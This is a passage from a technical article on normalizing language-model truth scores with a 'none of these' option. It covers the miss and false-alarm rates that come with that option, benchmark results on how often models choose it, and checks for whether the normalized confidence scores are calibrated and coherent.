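With n = 0.7, the divisor is 1.1, and the shares are 0.18, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.64. Models often handle negated statements badly, so it's worth also asking "Is at least one of these answers correct?" If the score for that question is m, the average (n + 1 − m) / 2 can replace n.

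The program can also calculate the score for "none of these" from the total of the other scores. If the total is below one, "none of these" gets one minus the total, which is 0.6 here. Otherwise it gets zero. This method follows DINCo's rule of never dividing by less than one, and it needs no extra prompt.

Finally, the program can add a fixed constant c to the divisor:

share of an answer = score / (total + c)

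share of none-of-these = c / (total + c).

With c = 0.6, the shares are again 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60. The constant works like a fixed truth score for "none of these". Its share depends only on the total, so a threshold on that share is equivalent to a threshold on the total.

The constant c also affects how answers to different questions rank against each other. With c = 0, the formula is plain joint normalization. With a very large c, the divisor is almost the same for every question, so the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, is close to what the raw scores give.

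### What happens when the scores are inflated

Now suppose all three answers are still wrong, but the model gives almost any answer a high score and scores these 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 2.2. The table shows the shares of the three answers, followed by the share of none-of-these in bold.

| Method | Raw scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | Raw scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own claim, n = 0.7 | 0.18, 0.09, 0.09, **0.64** | 0.31, 0.24, 0.21, **0.24** |
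| Remainder | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, **0.60** | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27, **0** |
| Constant, c = 0.6 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, **0.60** | 0.32, 0.25, 0.21, **0.21** |

The remainder method fails completely because the scores total more than one, leaving nothing for "none of these". The constant still gives that option some probability, but its share falls by two thirds just because the model now gives higher truth scores.

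Scoring the option as its own claim works only if its score, n, rises along with the other scores. Even then, n can't exceed 1, so if the other three scores total 2.2, the option's share can't exceed 1 / 3.2, or 0.31. A model that accepts all three answers may well reject the claim that none is correct, and if n is 0.1, the share is only 0.04. It is safer to compare n directly with the highest of the other scores, because the option then ranks first whenever n is larger, whatever the total.

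The table leaves out listing because list scores can't be calculated from separate truth scores. Listing may avoid the problem, since the model compares "None of these" directly with the answers, and a tendency to say "yes" doesn't directly affect a choice between letters.

Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem for the remainder method. Qwen3.8-27B's scores for three labels summed to 0.71 on average, although exactly one label always applied. The remainder method would have given "none of these" an average of at least 0.29, even though no label was missing.

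### How often models choose the option when it is right

Most of the evidence is about listing "none of these" among the answer choices. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU exam question with "none of the above", which was correct whenever the option it replaced had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for the new option were much less well calibrated. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

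Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions for which "None of the above" was a suitable option. It replaced the right answer in one version of the questions and a wrong answer in another. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| | Original options | Option replaces the right answer | Option replaces a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
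| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 53.1% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |

A model's accuracy on the original questions does not reliably predict how well it uses a "None of the above" option. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 with the original options but correctly chose "None of the above" less often.

Part of the drop could come from questions that the model can't answer, because it then can't detect that the right answer is missing. Wang and colleagues' study of "least incorrect" options rules this out, because it used only questions that the model reliably answered. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose it on only 60% of the MMLU questions, and Llama 3 70B on 23%.

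Solved examples helped some models on this test. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 24% to 49% when the prompt included examples in which "None of the above" was right. But the option was also right in every test question, so we can't tell whether the model became better at recognizing a missing answer or just more willing to choose the option.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same substitution to test whether models reason or match patterns. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, the team replaced the right answers to 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinical expert kept the 68 questions in which the new option was the only correct one. Accuracy fell by up to 38%. A reluctance to choose that kind of option would produce the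 same drop, so the result is weaker evidence about medical reasoning than it seems.

### The wrong answers matter more than the model

Munot also added "none of the above" to lists with no correct option and gave these lists to the same three models. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above".

| Options in the list | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
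| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The question's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of the human rights convention | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models almost always rejected options taken from unrelated questions. They did much worse on the legal lists, perhaps because all ten articles can seem relevant to a complaint against a state. Also, 847 of the dataset's 1,000 cases involved a violation, so choosing an article is usually right.

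Adding the option can also prevent a refusal. GPT-6 Luna refused one request, then answered it after Munot added "none of the above" to the list.

In JevBench, Feng tested this option without using correct answers, by replacing one option in a four-option question with "none of the other options". If the right answer is among the original four, the new option means the same as the one it replaced, so every probability should stay the same. The 21 models passed 46% of these tests on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 83.3%.

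Some failures are legitimate, because the new option covers more than the old one did if the right answer may lie outside the four options. Its probability can then be higher, but it should never be lower. It was lower by more than 0.05 in 111 of the 504 tests, so the models gave the new option too little probability in at least 22% of them.

### Newer models and the wording of instructions

For 2026 models, the best evidence comes from Kim and Jung's math questions, described in the previous section. They let models reply "ABSTAIN" instead of listing a "none of these" option, and they compared three instructions. In one, they mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers. In another, they also mentioned uncertainty, and in the third, they told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on questions they had reliably solved.

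| | Penalty only | Uncertainty | No valid option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Mentioning uncertainty made little difference for most of the models and made things worse for GPT-4.1-mini, so telling a model to abstain when it is unsure is no substitute for telling it that every option may be wrong.

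The wording of the option also matters. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the right option 47.6% of the time when that option read "None of the above" and 37.6% when it read "Answer not found". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared "None of the above" with "Something else" on math word problems where that option was always right. With five options, GPT-3.5 chose it 32% of the time when it read "None of the above" and 17% when it read "Something else". With eleven options, GPT-3.5 chose it only 11% to 12% of the time with either wording.

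"I don't know" is also a weaker choice. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) includes a method for questions with several correct options, in which the model keeps selecting options until it chooses one that means "stop". When that option was "I don't know" instead of "None of the above", all three models tested selected too many options more often and found the exact set of correct options slightly less often.

### Using the option to measure confidence

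A "none of these" option can be useful even if the program never returns it as an answer. Ren and colleagues had PaLM-2 choose from a list of its own generated answers plus "None of the above". They always returned the best generated answer, but used the probability of "None of the above" to decide how far to trust it.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its letter, option not listed | 58.3% | 0.532 |
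| Minus the probability of "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 |
| Separate truth score | 58.3% | 0.738 |
| Separate truth score minus the probability of "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 |

Adding a "none of these" option raised AUROC from barely above chance to 0.726 and lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points. Ren and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The last row's score isn't a probability, because it can be negative. For example, it is −0.4 when the truth score is 0.2 and the none-of-these probability is 0.6.

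The gain was large because list scores alone ranked PaLM-2's answers badly. The option added only 0.015 where a separate truth score was already available. The method also requires the probability of the letter assigned to "None of the above". Ren and colleagues couldn't test it on GPT-3 because OpenAI's service reported only the five most likely tokens, which didn't always include that letter.

### Why models choose it too rarely

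One reason is that models accept too many wrong answers, and even moderate error rates on single answers add up quickly over a list. When the right answer is removed from a four-option question, the model has to reject three wrong ones. As noted earlier, GPT-4o rejected single wrong options 73% of the time and Llama 3 70B 42% of the time. If those judgments were independent, the models would reject all three options 39% (0.73³) and 7% (0.42³) of the time. Both chose "None of the above" more often than that, at 60% and 23%, so comparing the answers in a list seems to help.

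The option is also rare in exams, so the model may have learned to give it a low probability. Tam and colleagues found it in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions, or 2.5%. This explanation would fit Wang and colleagues' results on questions about videos. When no other option was right, all six models gave "None of the above" a probability near zero in most cases and put high probability on a wrong answer.

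In the tests by Tam and colleagues, accuracy fell least in math and most in subjects such as business ethics. They suggest that a model can solve a math problem first and then find that its answer isn't listed, while in business ethics it has to compare the merits of the options, and one of them will always look best.

People have similar trouble. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was the right answer.

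### Choosing the option when a right answer is listed

The opposite error is to choose "None of these" when the list contains the right answer. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4% when the option replaced a wrong answer. These questions would have been easier for a model that ignored the option, because it had one fewer wrong answer to reject. Models therefore probably chose the option wrongly on at least 6% of the questions.

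In Munot's data, the three models chose the correct tool from ten tools plus "None" on 67% to 80% of lists, so they wrongly chose "None" on at most 20% to 33%. Kim and Jung did not let models abstain on the original questions, so their results don't show how often the same instructions would make a model reject a correct answer.

Training can reduce one error while increasing the other. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of these" option, using either correct solutions alone or pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The baseline in the table had the same kind of training on questions without the option.

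| Accuracy | Original options | Option is right | Option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| Trained on correct solutions | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained on pairs | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

Training on pairs doubled accuracy when "none of these" was right, but lowered it by 9.4 points when that option was wrong. The baseline avoided the option, which left it only three answers to choose from, so its 64.1% doesn't show that it used the option well.

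Whether the option is worth adding depends on how often the right answer is missing. Let r be the fraction of lists without a right answer. On the averages for the 28 models, the option gains 35.0 points on those lists and loses 6.4 points on the others. It raises overall accuracy when

0.350 × r > 0.064 × (1 − r),

which means when r is above about 15%. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is about 8%. These are rough figures. The option took the place of a wrong answer in those tests, and adding it to a full list could cost more. The calculation also treats a wrong answer and a withheld one as equally bad, while in practice a wrong answer is often worse.

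### Measuring both errors

An engineer needs to measure two rates. The miss rate is the proportion of lists without a right answer from which the program still picks an answer. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of lists with a right answer for which it returns "none of these". A single set of questions with known answers can give both:

1. Build a list for each question in the same way as the finished program will, and keep those that contain the right answer.
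2. Copy each list and replace the right answer with another plausible wrong one, so that both versions have the same length.
3. Have someone who knows the subject remove any question for which one of the remaining answers is defensible.
4. Run both versions and record the share of none-of-these for each list.
5. Calculate the two rates at several thresholds for that share.

The replacement in step 2 should be a close rival, because Munot's results show that a program could have a miss rate near zero on a test with random wrong answers and still fail on most real lists.

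The best threshold depends on r and on the cost of each error:

average cost = r × miss rate × cost of a wrong answer + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate × cost of a withheld answer.

The fraction r has to come from a sample of real lists, because the test set contains equal numbers of both kinds of list. The error rates in the table are invented. Withheld and wrong answers each carry a penalty of 1, except in the last column, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 5.

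| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost, r = 10% | Cost, r = 50% | Cost, r = 10%, wrong answers cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 30% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.310 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 12% | 0.128 | **0.160** | **0.208** |
| 0.6 | 45% | 4% | **0.081** | 0.245 | 0.261 |

If the right answer is rarely missing from the list, and a wrong answer is as bad as a mistaken "none of these", the program should return "none of these" only when that option's share is high. The threshold should be lower if the right answer is missing more often or if a wrong answer is the worse error.

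The constant method needs a value for c as well. A reasonable start is the value that gives none-of-these a share of r on a list with a typical total:

c = r × typical total / (1 − r).

If totals are usually about 1.2 and the right answer is missing from 20% of lists, c is 0.2 × 1.2 / 0.8, or 0.3. The engineer can then try nearby values and keep the one with the lowest Brier score on labelled lists, mixed so that a fraction r of them have no right answer.

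Both settings work only for the model and kind of list you chose them with. The total of the scores usually grows with the number of alternatives, so a constant that suits four answers will give "none of these" too small a share when there are ten.

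## Checking whether the repaired scores can be used

A raw total near one is some evidence that a model's scores are coherent, because the scores could have added up to something else. Joint normalization makes the shares sum to one whatever the model computed, so their sum is no longer evidence of coherence. List scores have the same limitation. Li and colleagues point out that a calibration report on Jev's yes/no answers would show that Jev scores single labels too high, but a report on its list scores would not.

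### Coherence without knowledge

In JevBench, Feng included a reference program that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the best of the 21 real models scored 83.9. The program's accuracy was 39.8%, which is chance level for the benchmark's mix of yes/no questions and questions with four or five answers.

The coherence score is the average over five groups of laws. The program gives every option the same probability, so it always satisfies the four groups that require answers to stay the same, keep their order or keep their ratios when the question changes. It satisfies 8 of the 17 laws (47.1%) in the fifth group, which covers how probabilities add up. It gives a claim and its negation 0.5 each, which sum to one as they should. But if two of four options merge, the merged option should get one half, and the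 program gives it one third because three options remain. The overall score is (4 × 100 + 47.1) / 5, or 89.4.

If a high temperature makes a real model's probabilities nearly equal, its coherence score moves toward 89.4. Accuracy stays the same, but the change shows in the Brier score, which was 0.602 for the reference program and between 0.145 and 0.541 for the real models.

More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. This was mostly because some types of model were weak at both. Among the 14 models built like ordinary text-generating models, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The most accurate, OneJev-4B, ranked tenth for coherence. Feng therefore recommends reading coherence alongside accuracy and the Brier score.

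### CoherenceBench

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is not enough either. Their benchmark, CoherenceBench, grades confidence scores on three axes:

- Structural coherence: do the scores obey the laws of probability, such as summing to one over rival answers?
- Faithfulness: does a score stay the same when the question or answer has different wording?
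- Usefulness: are the scores calibrated, and do they separate right answers from wrong ones?

The table gives the main results for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which answered each question 16 times. Calibration error here is a root-mean-square version of ECE. The second row covers two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The score for the whole question should equal the product of the scores for its steps.

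| | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from one | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average distance from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence and P(True) were badly calibrated in this test, even though the abstract describes common confidence estimates as appearing well calibrated but being incoherent. Most of their values were close to 0 or 1, which also explains why stated confidence obeyed the product rule so well, since the rule holds when every value in it is 1.

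Scores that sum to one can still be incoherent in other ways. Agreement between samples is the closest comparison to a normalized score, because it also sums to one by construction. But on 31% of the two-step questions, the model's agreement score was lower when the prompt supplied the answer to the first step, although this makes the question easier. Chance may explain some of these cases, since a score based on 16 samples can only change in steps of about 0.06.

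Matta and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for scores that would let someone bet against it at a sure profit. This improved structural coherence more than training on the Brier score did. But passing a coherence test is weaker evidence that a model's scores are useful if the model was trained on that test.

The five checks below therefore test things that normalization doesn't guarantee.

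### Check calibration on new labelled questions

The check uses several hundred questions of the kind the program will face, with known answers, that were not used to choose the temperature, the threshold or any other setting. It runs the whole program on them, including the generation of distractors. It then groups the main answers by share and compares each group's average share with its accuracy.

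The program fails if, for example, answers with shares around 0.7 are right only 45% of the time. Each group needs about 100 answers. At that size, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a gap under about nine points could be chance.

The repaired scores should also have a lower Brier score than a constant confidence would. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models against a baseline of 0.1875, the score from guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. Several reasonably accurate models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

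The questions have to be of the same kind because calibration often doesn't transfer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that extra models trained to judge answers could improve calibration on familiar kinds of question, but not consistently on programming and factual questions outside their training. Good overall calibration can also hide differences between topics. Shares of 0.6 can look calibrated when such answers are right 80% of the time in history and 40% in chemistry, so large topics are worth checking separately.

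If the shares rank answers well but are all too high or too low, scaling fitted to labelled answers can correct them.

### Delete the right answer

A model can be well calibrated when the right answer is among the options and still be overconfident when it is missing. The three models that Munot tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.01 to 0.03 on human rights cases in which a state had violated exactly one listed article. But as described earlier, the same models were highly confident in one article when the state had violated none.

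One way to test whether the scores reflect a missing right answer is to remove that answer and all its rewordings from each labelled list, run the normalization again, and compare the top share before and after. The top share should fall, and the share of "none of these" should rise. The program fails if a wrong answer takes the lead with a share similar to the previous top share.

Without a none-of-these option, the remaining shares must still add up to 1 after the right answer is deleted, so they rise. Deleting an alternative with a share of 0.5 doubles every other share, so 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4. List scores often don't fall when the right answer is removed either. Wang and colleagues tested six models on questions about videos and found that they were about as confident in their chosen option after the right one was removed as before.

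*When Confidence Fails* (2026) uses a variant for clinical questions, replacing the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This keeps the list the same length but tests a different judgment from "none of these".

The check should include the longest lists of alternatives the program will handle. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a decision model with an "empty" answer for cases where no option fits. With 20 options, the combined score of the wrong options exceeded the empty answer's score in 6% of the cases without a correct option. With 150 options, this rose to 74%, because many tiny scores add up.

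### Duplicate an option

One check is to add a reworded copy of the strongest wrong answer and run the program again. If the right answer's share falls, the program is not detecting duplicates.

This check is worth running on list scores too. In JevBench, models handled exact copies of an option no better than the near-duplicates described earlier. Rajput and colleagues found that adding a reworded copy of a wrong label changed Jev's top choice on about 15% of banking texts, compared with 1% when they repeated the same call. In a quarter of cases, the reworded copy scored higher than the original wording.

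### Add an absurd option

One way to check the scores is to add an absurd answer, such as Cleopatra as the designer of a modern bridge. If each answer is scored separately, this one should score close to zero and barely change the other answers' shares. A score of 0.4 would mean that the model gives substantial scores to almost any answer, so its scores for the plausible answers would also contain little information.

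The test for list scoring compares the ratio between two of the original options before and after adding the absurd one. The 21 models in JevBench passed a similar test 87% of the time on average, but the worst model passed 25% of the time. Some services return slightly different probabilities for identical calls, so running the original list twice shows how much the ratio changes without the added option. The added option is a problem only if it changes the ratio by more than that.

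### Normalize within two sets of alternatives

You can check the repaired scores by generating a second set of distractors that doesn't overlap with the first, normalizing the claim within each set, and comparing the claim's two shares. If the shares differ a lot, at least one set lacks strong alternatives to the claim.

Similar shares don't prove that either set of rivals is complete. Suppose a claim scores 0.8, and the rivals' scores in each set add up to 0.8. The claim's share is 0.5 in each set, but it falls to 0.8 / 2.4, or 0.33, when the sets are combined. So the program should also normalize over the combined set, and the check fails if that share is much lower than the first one.

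When an option is deleted from a scored list, the remaining options' new shares should match their old shares rescaled to sum to 1. Munot removed the higher-scoring of two correct passages from HotpotQA lists. On lists where the remaining options had a combined share of at least 0.1 before the deletion, rescaling predicted an average share of 0.80 for the other correct passage, but Jev gave it 0.67.

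### Why a threshold depends on the length of the list

If a model has no information and no preference, each of n options gets a share of 1/n. With two options, a share of 0.4 is below this baseline of 0.5, and the rival has 0.6. With ten options, the same share is four times the baseline of 0.1 and six times the average rival's share of 0.067.

The next table shows a claim that scores 0.9 while every rival scores 0.3.

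| Number of options | Share with no information | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

A program with a threshold of 0.6 accepts the claim only when it has a single alternative, even though the claim's raw score stays the same. If normalized scores were calibrated for every number of alternatives, 0.4 would always mean a 40% chance that the claim is true, and the program could use one threshold. Normalization doesn't guarantee this calibration, so it needs checking for each number of distinct alternatives unless that number is fixed.

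Real models' scores may also be far from 1/n when they have no information. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests a small decision model on documents that contain no evidence about the question. Guessing would have been right 27% of the time, but the model's average confidence was 0.57. On a sentiment question with three possible answers, it gave the same answer for 91% of the documents. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text is therefore a quick way to find the score a threshold has to exceed.

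Thresholds don't carry over between question formats either. Li and colleagues rescaled yes/no scores to sum to one, but the rescaled scores still differed from the list scores for the same labels by 0.096 on average for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen3.8-27B.

### A complete example

Suppose someone asks who designed a bridge, and the model answers "Mara Ellwood". The program prompts the model for four other guesses, reads a truth score for each name, and merges two versions of the same name by averaging their scores.

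The model also scores the claim that none of the names is correct (0.22) and the claim that at least one is (0.90). The average described in the previous section, (0.22 + 1 − 0.90) / 2, gives "none of these" a score of 0.16. All the numbers are invented.

| Alternative | Raw truth score | Score after merging | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellwood | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Tobias Renn / T. Renn | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
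| Ines Farrow | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Paul Achter | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The scores for the four people total 1.44, and adding the score for "none of these" gives a divisor of 1.60. Using labelled lists with four distinct answers, the engineer set the program to accept the main answer if its share is above 0.6 and to return "none of these" if that option's share is above 0.3. Here the shares are 0.50 and 0.10, so the program sends the question to a person. It would have accepted the answer if it had compared the raw score of 0.80 with the 0.6 threshold.

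The question is in the labelled test set, and Ellwood is correct, so the engineer can also run the other four checks on it.

| Change | New result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Ellwood | Renn 0.31, none-of-these 0.50 | Pass |
| Add another wording of "Tobias Renn", scored 0.40 | Ellwood 0.50 after merging | Pass |
| Add Cleopatra, scored 0.02 | Ellwood 0.49 | Pass |
| Use three new rivals, scored 0.56, 0.30 and 0.10 | Ellwood 0.42, or 0.31 with both sets combined | Fail |

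For the deletion, the program asked the two questions about none-of-these again, and the score for none-of-these rose to 0.64. Without that option, Renn's share would have been 0.40 / 0.64, or 0.63, and the program would have accepted a wrong answer. In the other rows, none-of-these still scores 0.16. If the program had failed to merge the new wording of Renn's name, Ellwood's share would have fallen to 0.40.

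The last row shows that the first set lacked a strong rival. If this happens on many test questions, the engineer should generate more distractors and choose a new threshold for the longer lists.

### Counting the calls

| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 1 |
| List four distractors | 1 |
| Read five truth scores | 5 |
| Score none-of-these with two questions | 2 |
| **Normal use** | **9** |
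| Delete the right answer | 2 |
| Add a duplicate | 3 |
| Add an absurd option | 3 |
| Use a second set of distractors | 6 |
| Combine the two sets | 2 |
| **Four checks** | **16** |

Each check repeats the two none-of-these questions, because they show the list, but reuses all the other scores. The count of calls excludes the small entailment model that finds duplicates, and assumes that the engineer writes the duplicate and the absurd option without using the language model. By comparison, a raw truth score takes two calls, one to generate the answer and one to score it.

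The checks run only on the test set, so 300 labelled questions at 25 calls each take 7,500 calls. Li and colleagues paid $0.076 for 3,360 calls to Jev. At that rate, 7,500 calls would cost 17 cents, but Jev can only score answers, and larger models cost more.

Some services can also combine calls. Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in one request to Jev, and this changed its average probability for the right label by less than 0.001. With other models, questions in the same request do affect each other, so combining calls needs testing first.

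### Report the total beside the share

The program should store the total and the number of alternatives with every share. The record for the bridge would list Mara Ellwood with a raw score of 0.80, a total of 1.44 over four people, a share of 0.50, and 0.10 for "none of these", and note that the case was sent to a person. A share of 0.50 with a total of 0.4 would need a different investigation (see the earlier section on totals).

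Storing the total also helps after a model update. If typical totals rise from 1.4 to 2.5, the new model is rating more rival answers as true, and the old threshold needs checking. The shares don't show this rise because they still sum to one.
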